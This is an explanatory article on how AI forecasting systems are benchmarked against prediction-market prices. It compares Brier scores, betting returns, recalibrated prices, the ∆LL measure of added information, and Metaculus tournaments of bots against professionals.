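A forecaster who copies the market price can do well on ForecastBench, but she can't expect to make money, because at that price she has no reason to prefer betting yes to betting no. Some newer benchmarks therefore measure the profit an AI system would make, or how much its forecasts improve on the price. These measures don't reward copying, but they aren't pure measures of forecasting skill.

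### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark. Every day at midnight UTC, a program selects 20 unresolved events from Kalshi, favoring popular ones and a mix of subjects. GPT-4o searches the web for news about each event, and every model gets the same news along with the current market prices. The models forecast each event several times, and each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the closing time.

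The researchers compare the models with a market baseline, which always gives the price as its probability. They also simulate spending $1 on each contract, betting on yes if the model's probability is above the price and on no if it is below, however small the difference. At 25 cents, $1 buys four contracts, which pay $4 or nothing. An average return of $1 means the model broke even.

The published standings cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The table shows some of the 24 entries, and one of the 24 is the market baseline.

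| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier rank | Average return on $1 | Return rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 6 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 3 | $0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.884 | 14 |

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but lost less money than Grok-4. Some of these differences are luck. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from about $0.89 to $1.08, and GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market is smaller than the margin of error on either score.

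No model broke even, although the simulation charges no fees and assumes that yes and no together cost exactly $1. The betting rule probably explains part of the losses. It spends as much on a 2-cent contract as on a 60-cent one, and people who buy cheap contracts on Kalshi lose most of the money they put into them. A model could move up the ranking just by buying fewer cheap contracts.

The market baseline's return doesn't measure forecasting skill. Its forecasts always equal the market prices, so they give no reason to bet, but the rule in the main text settles ties in favor of yes. If the researchers applied that rule, the baseline's 10% loss is the loss from buying yes on everything.

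The researchers also report Sharpe ratios, a common way to compare investments that divides the average gain by its volatility. The ratio works badly when every forecaster loses money, because higher volatility makes a loss look smaller. Claude Opus 4.1 drops from first to 14th on this measure, and o3 takes the lead.

### Foresight Arena

Agents in Foresight Arena forecast about seven heavily traded Polymarket questions each round, without betting on them. Each agent submits a coded version of its forecasts to a blockchain before a deadline and reveals them afterward, so it can't copy its competitors or change its answers. At the deadline, the program records each question's mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. An agent's Alpha Score measures how much more accurate its forecasts are than those prices.

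Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer this to profit because an agent can't improve its expected score by betting more or timing its trades better. The drawback is that detecting a small edge takes many questions. They calculate that an edge of 0.05 takes 56 questions to detect, an edge of 0.02 takes 350, and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567, or about 800 rounds. These numbers assume forecasts 15 points from the price. If the forecasts are half as far away, detecting the same edge takes a quarter as many questions.

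The paper's leaderboard uses the names of real models, but only as placeholders for simulated agents. After 350 questions, the three agents that had information about the true probabilities led the market by 0.003 to 0.005. None of these leads was statistically significant, so a benchmark of this size could easily miss a real but small advantage.

### Four agents at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) measured both the accuracy and the profit of four AI agents. About 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. This produced 416 forecasts. The market's probabilities came from bookmakers' odds, with the bookmaker's margin removed. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all three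 results, so a forecast of one-third for each would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Total staked | Profit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market odds | 0.4688 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
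| $100 on every favorite | – | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

No agent beat the market's Brier score overall, though the gaps were tiny. Claude and Grok had slightly better log scores than the market, and every agent except Gemini had a slightly better Brier score than the market in the 32 knockout matches. All four agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely tracked the odds.

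Claude and Grok were almost equally accurate, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. Grok nearly always bet on the favorite, while 58% of Claude's bets were on a draw or an underdog. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market is unprofitable for all four agents, but Grok earned a 33% return on its five bets of this kind. Five bets are too few to show whether betting against the market is profitable for Grok.

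Betting $100 on every favorite earned more than any of the agents did, mostly because the total stake was larger. The return per dollar was about the same as Grok's. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament, winning 78% of the time when their odds implied about 62%. This may have been luck. The return on 104 fair bets at around 60 cents has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a gain of 10% isn't unusual. Polymarket's sports contracts also don't show the favorite–longshot bias, so there is little reason to expect the same profit at the next World Cup.

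### Why profit and accuracy disagree

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derived the exact relationship between profit and accuracy. As before, f is the forecast, m the price and q the true probability. Suppose a forecaster buys 2(f − m) yes contracts, or buys no if that number is negative, so that she bets more when she disagrees more with the price. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, her expected profit before trading costs is

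2(f−m)(q−m) = [(m−q)² − (f−q)²] + (f−m)².

The part in brackets is her expected edge over the price. The last term is the squared distance between her forecast and the price, which is never negative. She can therefore make money with a worse Brier score than the market's. The table shows three forecasts for an event with a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%.

| Forecast | Expected edge | Squared distance from price | Expected profit |
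|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.0800 | 0.1600 | +$0.08 |
| 55% | +0.0075 | 0.0025 | +$0.01 |
| 45% | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 |

The 90% forecast is the least accurate but earns the most, because it is on the right side of the price and leads to the biggest bet. The 45% forecast is closer to the true probability but on the wrong side of the price.

The formula also connects profit to the averaging test in the AIA Forecaster study. Bets sized by the formula make money before costs exactly when some mix of the forecast and the price would beat the price alone. Both require the forecaster's Brier score to be worse than the price's by less than the average squared distance between forecast and price. On that study's liquid questions, the average squared distance was 0.044 and the Brier score gap was 0.015, so such bets would have earned the difference, about 2.9 cents each, before costs. A trading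 profit can therefore show that averaging a forecaster's predictions with the market price would improve on the price, even if the forecaster is less accurate than the market.

A good forecaster can lose money by betting the same amount on every contract. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 80% on a contract that costs 50 cents, then forecasts 6% on two 5-cent contracts whose true probability is 2%. Its average edge over the price is 0.03, which is excellent. But if it spends $1 on each contract, it will on average gain 60 cents on the first and lose 60 cents on each of the others, for a net loss of 20% of the money bet. Under the formula, it would buy 30 times as many contracts on the first question as on either of the others, and would make a profit on average.

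When every bet is the same size, the average return also depends on a few longshots. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a soccer match in which o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance and the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake, enough to cover eight losing bets. One win isn't enough to tell whether 30% was a better forecast than 11%.

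Supporters of profit as a measure of skill argue that it rewards forecasters for being right where the market is wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, note that buying at 99 cents and being right shows almost nothing, while buying at 20 cents and being right suggests real insight. That argument is reasonable over hundreds of bets. Crane and Strumpf found that trading profit and Brier scores ranked forecasters the same way in the 2024 presidential race, but both rankings depended on the outcome of that one race.

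### A profitable rule that knows nothing

A program could buy every favorite without reading the question, and answer 100% if it also had to give a probability. The table uses the win rate for all Kalshi contracts from Bürgi and colleagues' regression and two of Le's estimates for political contracts. The last column adds 1.5 cents to the price: 1 cent for half of a 2-cent spread and half a cent for fees.

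| Favorites bought | Win rate | Program's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Return before costs | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 90 cents | 91.3% | 0.087 | 0.080 | +1.5% | −0.2% |
| Politics, 70 cents, higher estimate | 82.5% | 0.175 | 0.160 | +17.9% | +15.4% |
| Politics, 70 cents, lower estimate | 75% | 0.250 | 0.190 | +7.1% | +4.9% |

The program has a worse Brier score than the price in all three rows, but it makes money before costs. The ordinary favorite–longshot bias is too small to cover the costs. The same is true on Polymarket, where Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found returns of 0.3% to 0.8% on favorites, less than the 1% or so lost by paying one extra cent for a 95-cent contract.

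In political markets, the program could look like a skilled trader. If the higher estimate is right, about 57 independent bets would usually show a statistically significant profit before costs. An AI trader's profit on political favorites is therefore weak evidence that it understands politics. The AI's developer should compare that profit with what the program would have earned on the same contracts.

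### Spreads, fees and thin trading

Zhang and colleagues gave AI models real money to trade, and they note that the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 has lost 2 cents. They count that loss at once by valuing every open position at the price a buyer would currently pay.

The spread can also prevent a forecaster from profiting even when she is more accurate than the market. Suppose buyers offer 58 cents for yes and sellers want 62. A forecaster who correctly answers 61% is more accurate than the mid-price of 60 cents, but she can't profit by accepting either offer. Gu and colleagues therefore adjust their strategy so that it buys yes only if the forecast is above the seller's price, buys no only if the forecast is below the buyer's price, and otherwise doesn't bet.

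Only a limited number of contracts are available at the quoted price. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at 60 cents, 100 at 63 and 100 at 67, and the true chance is 65%. A simulation that lets a model buy all 300 at 60 cents shows an expected profit of $15. In the real market, the 300 contracts cost $190 and are worth $195 on average, so the expected profit is $5. Buying only the cheapest 200 would raise it to $7.

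Simulated trades also have an advantage because, in Zhang and colleagues' study, they always went through, whereas the exchange often rejected a live model's order because nobody would trade at its price. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) makes simulations more realistic by replaying Kalshi's records of offers and trades and charging fees. Arora and Malpani found that agents that ignore costs when trading can do badly.

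Research costs money too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and cost $8. If contracts are mispriced by 5 cents each, a trader has to buy 160 to cover the cost of that forecast.

### The hour of the price

The price and the forecast should come from the same moment. Suppose a benchmark records a price of 60 cents at noon, then news at 3 p.m. raises the true chance to 80% and the price rises to 80 cents. A model that searches the web at 6 p.m. and answers 80% has an expected Brier score 0.04 better than the noon price but no better than the 6 p.m. price. It beats the noon price only because it had access to six more hours of news.

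The World Cup comparison may have this problem. Ding and colleagues used opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker. The agents could read newer odds and team news the day before the match, which may explain their slight lead in the knockout rounds. Foresight Arena largely avoids the problem by recording the price at the deadline. Its standard AI agent starts up to ten minutes earlier, which gives the market a slight advantage.

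Yang and colleagues found that several leading models beat the market when they forecast long before an event resolved, but the market did better in the final hours because traders reacted faster to news. They excluded forecasts from the last three hours because these mostly reflect access to current information. That is sensible if they want to compare the models' reasoning, but it also removes the period when the market is strongest.

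### Which questions count

The choice of questions can change how many models beat the market. Sports made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events, so the researchers repeated the comparison with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and other subjects. GPT-5's edge over the price grew from 0.009 to 0.021, and the number of models ahead of the market rose from two to three out of five. The balanced set had only 152 events, so luck could explain the change.

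Lightning Rod Labs, which trains forecasting models, published the criteria it used to select Polymarket questions for testing its own model, Foresight-32B. The questions had to be open on July 25, 2025, be due to resolve within a month, have at least $1,000 in trading volume and be priced between 5 and 95 cents. 251 questions met these criteria. The company says most Polymarket questions are priced near 0 or 100 cents, often because the outcome is already clear but the market hasn't officially closed.

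Foresight-32B, which did not see the market prices, scored 0.199, and the market scored 0.170. Suppose the company had also kept nearly settled questions, three for every question it scored. If both had scored close to zero on those, the market's average would have fallen to about 0.043 and the model's to 0.050. The gap would have shrunk from 0.029 to 0.007 without any change in skill. If the model had instead lacked the latest news and answered 20% on the added questions when they were already certain to resolve as no, its average would have been about 0.080, nearly twice the market's.

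The filter also affects profit. It removes the cheapest contracts, on which buyers usually lose the most per dollar, and keeps those in the middle of the price range, where errors in political prices are largest.

Lightning Rod Labs reports that Foresight-32B made a profit despite being less accurate than the market. This is possible under Gu and colleagues' formula. If bets are sized in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, a model with this score would profit before costs when that gap is typically more than 17 points. But the company used a different rule, buying one contract whenever the model disagreed with the price by more than the model's own average calibration error. If it measured that error on the same 251 questions, the rule used outcomes that nobody knew on July 25.

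### Reports of large profits

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of an AI forecasting startup said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% and to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

Real profits are better evidence than simulated ones in several respects. Live traders can't use information from the future, which can leak into a simulation. Other traders actually took the other side of each bet at the price shown, and the profit is what remains after spreads and exchange fees. If the accounts are complete, large profits from many separate bets show that the trader found prices that were wrong by more than the cost of trading.

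Luck alone is unlikely to explain the $2 million. With fair prices and no costs, no betting strategy has more than a 1-in-K chance of multiplying its money by K. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. Even if 100 startups had tried, the chance that at least one succeeded by luck would be below 0.2%.

That calculation changes if many more people try. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket. If each owner had started with $35 and kept betting everything at fair prices until they reached $2 million or went broke, about 43 would have succeeded. Few people bet this way. A full list of the founder's trades would show whether the money came from a few huge wins or thousands of small ones.

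Undisclosed deposits and losses matter even more. If the founder had added $500,000, the money would only have grown about fourfold, which can happen by luck up to a quarter of the time. Losses in other accounts would also weaken the evidence. The stock market claim is easier to explain by luck. If a portfolio's yearly return typically differs from the market's by 15 percentage points in either direction, about one in 20 unskilled managers will beat the market by at least 25 points in a given year, and they are the most likely to talk about their returns at a conference.

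Prediction Arena is smaller but reports results for every participant. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026, and all six lost money, between 16% and 30.8%. One version of Grok was up 15.5% on February 6 but finished down 20%. If its developer had announced the result in early February and stopped reporting, the model would have looked successful. On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own markets, they lost an average of 1.1% in four weeks, but one of the six never traded.

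These models were older, and the researchers had given them only basic tools, so their losses don't contradict the startups' claims. Astral Codex Ten offers another explanation for the profits: an AI can check hundreds of markets a week and trade before others correct the price. A system can have this advantage without forecasting better than a careful person with more time. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest. His company, Preseen, also had a bot in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people and AI systems. The bot finished third in the spring but was in 40th place partway through the summer round.

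## Testing whether a forecaster knows more than the price

An AI system can profit in political markets, or get a better Brier score than the price, just by moving every price further from 50%. To test whether it also has information about the events, researchers can compare its forecasts with prices already corrected in this way, measure how much combining its forecasts with the price improves accuracy, or compare it with people instead of prices.

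### A corrected price as a second opponent

A recalibrated price is a market price adjusted by a formula fitted to past prices and outcomes. For example, a researcher can fit Le's regression on resolved questions, then apply the fitted intercept and slope to the prices of later questions and require the AI to beat the recalibrated prices. The formula contains no news about the later events, so an AI that only makes the same correction won't beat them.

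Suppose a set of political contracts all cost 70 cents and win 82.5% of the time, which is one of the higher estimates from Le's data. Half of them have a 75% chance of winning and the other half have a 90% chance, but traders haven't noticed the difference. The table compares four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Answers for the two halves | Expected Brier score | Edge over the raw price | Edge over the recalibrated price |
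|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 70%, 70% | 0.1600 | 0 | −0.0156 |
| Corrects the price | 82.5%, 82.5% | 0.1444 | +0.0156 | 0 |
| Sees the difference, but is too moderate | 62.5%, 77.5% | 0.1544 | +0.0056 | −0.0100 |
| Knows the true chances | 75%, 90% | 0.1388 | +0.0213 | +0.0056 |

The forecaster who corrects the price knows nothing about individual contracts beyond their prices, yet she beats the raw price by 0.0156. The forecaster who knows the true chances also gets almost three-quarters of her edge over the raw price from correction.

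On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' margin over the price was 0.0173, slightly more than the gain from correcting such a contract. This doesn't mean that they merely corrected prices, because Le's estimate comes from real-money trading on Kalshi, while most of ForecastBench's prices come from markets without real money and about half are near 0 or 100%. With Le's lower slope of 1.29, the gain would be a seventh of the superforecasters' margin.

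More direct evidence comes from Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint whose authors build forecasting systems. They apparently fitted a correction to the price on some questions from one ForecastBench round and applied it to others from the same round. This improved the price's Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047. They call the gain modest, but 0.009 is half the superforecasters' margin. The gain may also be overstated, because questions from the same round can depend on the same events, an advantage that a correction fitted on earlier rounds wouldn't have had.

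A bad correction makes the test too easy. If the researcher applies a slope of 1.83 to contracts that were already well calibrated, she turns 70% into 82.5% and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0156. A system could then beat the recalibrated price just by copying the raw price, so the AI should have to beat both.

### How often a correction helps

Small samples can easily produce a bad correction to market prices. In *Winning by Peeking*, 33 of the 178 Polymarket contracts cost between 20 and 30 cents. Their prices implied that 25% would win, but only 12% did. Lowering those prices by 13 points would improve the Brier score on the same 33 contracts by about 0.017. But this 13-point gap was the largest among ten price bands, and only 1.7 standard errors from zero. If the prices were right, the same correction would worsen the Brier score on later contracts by about 0.017.

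Pooling the bands gives a fairer test. The prices of the 160 contracts at or below 55 cents implied 60 wins, but 50 won (p = 0.087). This shortfall is consistent with the favorite–longshot bias but isn't statistically significant, and five of the ten bands deviated the other way.

Larger samples don't guarantee a gain either. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to earlier Polymarket temperature contracts and tested it on 310 events from July 2026. The average log score improved only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of their three accuracy measures improved significantly. Most cheap and mid-priced contracts were already nearly calibrated. The large errors were in contracts costing 75 to 95 cents in the 12 hours before the day's peak temperature. Six hours before the peak, these contracts were about ten points too expensive, but there were too few of them to change the average much.

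A formula for correcting prices may also need more information than the price. Qiu and Qiu found that cheap temperature contracts were slightly overpriced two days ahead and slightly underpriced a few hours before the peak, so an adjustment based only on price can't fix both errors. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that Kalshi's sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not near its end. Parlays, which pay only if all of several results happen, also cost more than the prices of the individual results implied, and the markup grew with the number of results.

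*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied markets on whether people would achieve their own goals, where traders were too optimistic. A correction fitted on markets that resolved before 2025 improved the Brier score of final prices in later markets by 1.5%, which could be due to chance. A correction to prices from one day after a market opened improved the score by 2.5%, which was statistically significant. The gains were small because the prices' main weakness was failing to distinguish people who would succeed from people who would fail, and a formula that uses only the price can't supply that information.

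If recalibrating the market price doesn't make it more accurate, the recalibrated price is about as hard to beat as the raw one. Requiring an AI to beat both is then only a little harder for a forecaster that knows more than the price, and an AI that beats the recalibrated price didn't get its edge from that correction.

### Why subtracting the price's score doesn't change a ranking

Some benchmarks rank forecasters by their edge over the price in the hope of rewarding those who know something the market doesn't. Vaticinus Research proves that this can't work if everyone answers the same questions. Let Bf be forecaster f's Brier score and M the price's Brier score on those questions. Then

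edge of f = M − Bf,

and for any two forecasters f and g,

edge of f − edge of g = (M − Bf) − (M − Bg) = Bg − Bf.

The price's score, M, cancels when we compare two forecasters' edges, so the forecaster with the lower Brier score always has the higher edge. The same would be true if M were the score of a coin flip.

Price bias affects claims about beating the market, but not the order of the forecasters. Suppose three forecasters score 0.150, 0.160 and 0.175, where lower is better. If the price scores 0.155, only the first beats it. If errors in the price raise its score to 0.170, the first two beat it, but the ranking of the three stays the same. This result doesn't apply when forecasts are scored against the price instead of the outcome, and a model that sees a wrong price can still copy it.

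The result follows from the algebra, and Vaticinus Research confirmed it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The July 2024 round illustrates the group's objection to ranking by edge. The price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt in the test. The top entry, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100 and was one of 14 entries in the top 15 that had the price in their prompts. A table of edges over the market would have put mostly models that had seen the price at the top, even though it would have looked like a measure of original insight.

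The proof needs an extra step when forecasters answer different questions. A researcher can jointly estimate one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. The question's effect captures everything that is the same for all forecasters who answered it, including the price's score. Among 23 superforecasters who had answered different questions, the rankings by raw edge and by raw Brier score had a correlation of only 0.358, but the two rankings were identical after this adjustment.

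ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard doesn't use this method for market questions, so errors in prices can still change the order of forecasters from different rounds.

Vaticinus Research concludes that benchmarks should never publish the edge as a ranking. That is sensible if readers would take the order as evidence that forecasters added information. But the edge has a meaningful zero, which a Brier score lacks, and readers need that zero to tell whether any forecaster beat the price.

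### Measuring what a forecast adds

Beating the price and adding information to it are different things. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian soccer, criticizes a common design in which researchers give a model the bookmaker's odds as an input and then praise it for coming close to the bookmaker's accuracy. Such a model may have lost information that was in the odds.

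The opposite mistake is also possible. The overly moderate forecaster in the earlier table can distinguish the two kinds of contract, which the market can't, but she loses to the recalibrated price. Vaticinus Research uses a measure called ∆LL that gives her credit. It compares two regressions, each fitted to the outcomes:

logit P(outcome = 1) = a + b · logit(price)

logit P(outcome = 1) = a + b · logit(price) + c · logit(forecast).

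The log-likelihood, LL, is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a regression gives to the actual outcomes. With N questions,

∆LL = (LL with the forecast − LL without it) / N.

∆LL is the average improvement in log score from adding the forecast to a model that already includes the price. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

In the earlier example, ∆LL is zero for the forecaster who copies the price and for the one who corrects it. It is 0.020 for both forecasters who can tell the contracts apart, because the regression rescales the moderate forecasts. It would also be 0.020 for someone who had the two kinds of contract exactly backward, since c can be negative. ∆LL therefore shows whether someone could use a forecast to improve on the price, but not whether the forecast is good on its own. Vaticinus Research recommends reporting ∆LL next to the Brier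 score.

∆LL is also biased upward. Adding a variable to a regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, so even random forecasts get a positive ∆LL. With N questions, the average bias is about 1/(2N), or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.0125 for 40. Recent ForecastBench rounds have far fewer resolved questions than older ones, so without a correction, newer models would seem to add more information just because fewer of their questions had resolved. Vaticinus Research subtracts 1/(2N) from each result.

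### What models and superforecasters added

The researchers analyzed 370,972 forecasts by AI models from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Their average ∆LL was 0.0046 before the correction and 0.0012 after it. The average didn't rise over time, with an estimated trend of −0.004 a year (95% interval: −0.008 to −0.002).

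Superforecasters had an average ∆LL of 0.091 in July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts. If a market priced every contract at 50 cents when half had a higher chance of paying out and half a lower one, a forecaster with a ∆LL of 0.091 could separate contracts with a 71% chance from those with a 29% chance. A forecaster with a ∆LL of 0.0012 could only separate 52.5% from 47.5%.

The preprint describes the superforecasters' figure as about 75 times the models', but that ratio is unstable because the models' figure is so close to zero. On the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, the models' average was slightly negative, at −0.003, and the superforecasters' was 0.084. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, which excludes zero but includes differences as small as a twentieth of the estimate.

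The small number of questions is a particular problem for the human figure, because the 23 superforecasters in the analysis answered only about 28 market questions each and the larger regression estimates three numbers from them. Subtracting 1/(2N) lowers the superforecasters' average from 0.109 to 0.091, but this correction is only approximate in such small samples. The researchers checked the correction for the models by fitting the regressions on half of the questions and testing them on the other half, which gave −0.001. The superforecasters had answered too few questions for that check.

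The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the price reflected. The preprint seems to use the price recorded for the prompt, ten days before the forecasts were due. On the 56 questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.087, so the superforecasters led by 0.044. Dominus used the price from the due date and found a lead of 0.0173 on 57 questions. More than half of the lead in the preprint may therefore reflect news that traders had learned by the due date. The superforecasters could use some of that news, but most of the models had no live web search.

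The lack of search also limits what the result shows about AI. A model that answers mainly from memory will rarely know something that traders don't. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), every model without search scored 1.8 to 10.8 points worse than the market on the Brier Index, and the gap closed only when models could search. But an agent that finds the same news as traders and reaches the same probability still provides no information beyond the price.

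Vaticinus Research also looked at AI systems from outside developers, many of which do research before forecasting. They had an average ∆LL of 0.0040, compared with 0.0012 for the main group (p = 0.04). Vaticinus hypothesizes that research adds information where larger models don't. But the outside systems' average falls almost to zero without the best of the 13 rounds. Some of these systems also search the live web, so they could have copied a newer price, which would add information to the ten-day-old price without any forecasting. However, an average over many entries can hide a strong one, such as Cassi's.

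∆LL can't yet identify such an entry reliably. The researchers split the questions in half at random, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 for the Brier score, but only 0.09 for ∆LL and 0.22 for the coefficient c. ∆LL is useful for large groups of forecasts, but if a leaderboard ranked individual systems by it, their order would mostly be due to luck.

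The preprint and another study disagree on whether seeing the price reduces what a model adds. Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Seeing the price improved the Brier score in all 17 model families, while ∆LL stayed close to zero (0.0008 without the price and 0.0028 with it). *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used a different measure of the gain from combining a model's forecast with one from a market, crowd or statistical model. That gain fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 when the model saw the other forecast first. Both gains are small, but the drop is a reason to hide the price when testing for added information. The same study found that models contributed less when more people had taken part in the market or crowd forecast, so they may add more in thinly traded markets.

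### Can a correction pass for added information?

The Vaticinus preprint acknowledges that some of the superforecasters' ∆LL may come from correcting known errors in prices. The definition of ∆LL already rules out the simplest case, in which a forecaster just moves all prices away from 50%. The regression without the forecast has its own intercept and slope, so it can make that correction by itself, and the forecaster adds nothing, however badly the prices are compressed toward 50%.

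But that regression applies the same correction to every question. Suppose half of the contracts at 70 cents are about politics and win 82.5% of the time, while the other half are about sports and win 70%. The regression uses only the price, so it gives all of them a probability of about 76%. A program that gives 82.5% for politics and 70% for sports gets a ∆LL of 0.011, nine times the models' average, although it uses no information about each question except its subject. It would need more information than the subject to match the superforecasters' 0.091.

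A fairer test would first correct each price for subject and time left, using data from earlier rounds, and then measure what the forecast adds. Vaticinus Research tried a simpler version, recalibrating the price with questions from the same round. This raised the models' ∆LL to 0.05, although they had shown almost no added information before. The correction was so noisy that the models' forecasts, many of which resembled the original price, helped to undo it, so Vaticinus Research calls the result inconclusive. A much larger set of past prices, like those economists have collected from Kalshi and Polymarket, would give a more stable correction, but only for questions from those exchanges.

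### Comparing bots with professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of biased prices by comparing AI systems directly with people. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI bots answer some of the same questions as professional forecasters, who have excellent records on the site. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

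It then combined the ten best bots into a team. To avoid choosing bots that had merely been lucky on the shared questions, it selected them by their scores on the other questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the professionals forecast 70%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

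| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals give the actual outcome a 70% chance, a score of −20 is like giving it 57%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 69.8%. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the small change between spring and summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

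Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' summer lead implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with equal skill but also with a true lead of about six points for either side. If a political contract is priced at 70 cents but the true chance is 82.5%, a forecaster who corrects the price would lead one who copies it by about four points on average, and a tournament of this size could miss even that difference.

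The result also depends on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The type of question may matter too. In the spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions but +3.47 on questions that asked for a number, though both samples were small. Benchmarks based on market prices mostly use yes-or-no questions.

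Leaving out prices prevents an error in a market price from inflating either team's score, and it lets Metaculus ask questions that have no market, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus also collects new human forecasts for each tournament, whereas ForecastBench compares bots with old ones.

The main disadvantage is that the score doesn't show whether either team knows more than the market. Two equally good teams could both be more accurate than the price or both less accurate. Professionals also take time to answer questions, which limits the size of the test, whereas a program can collect thousands of prices with almost no effort.

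Market prices can still influence the forecasts. Metaculus doesn't mention a ban on looking them up, and its own bots search the web before answering. If both teams relied on the same price, they would tie even when that price was wrong.
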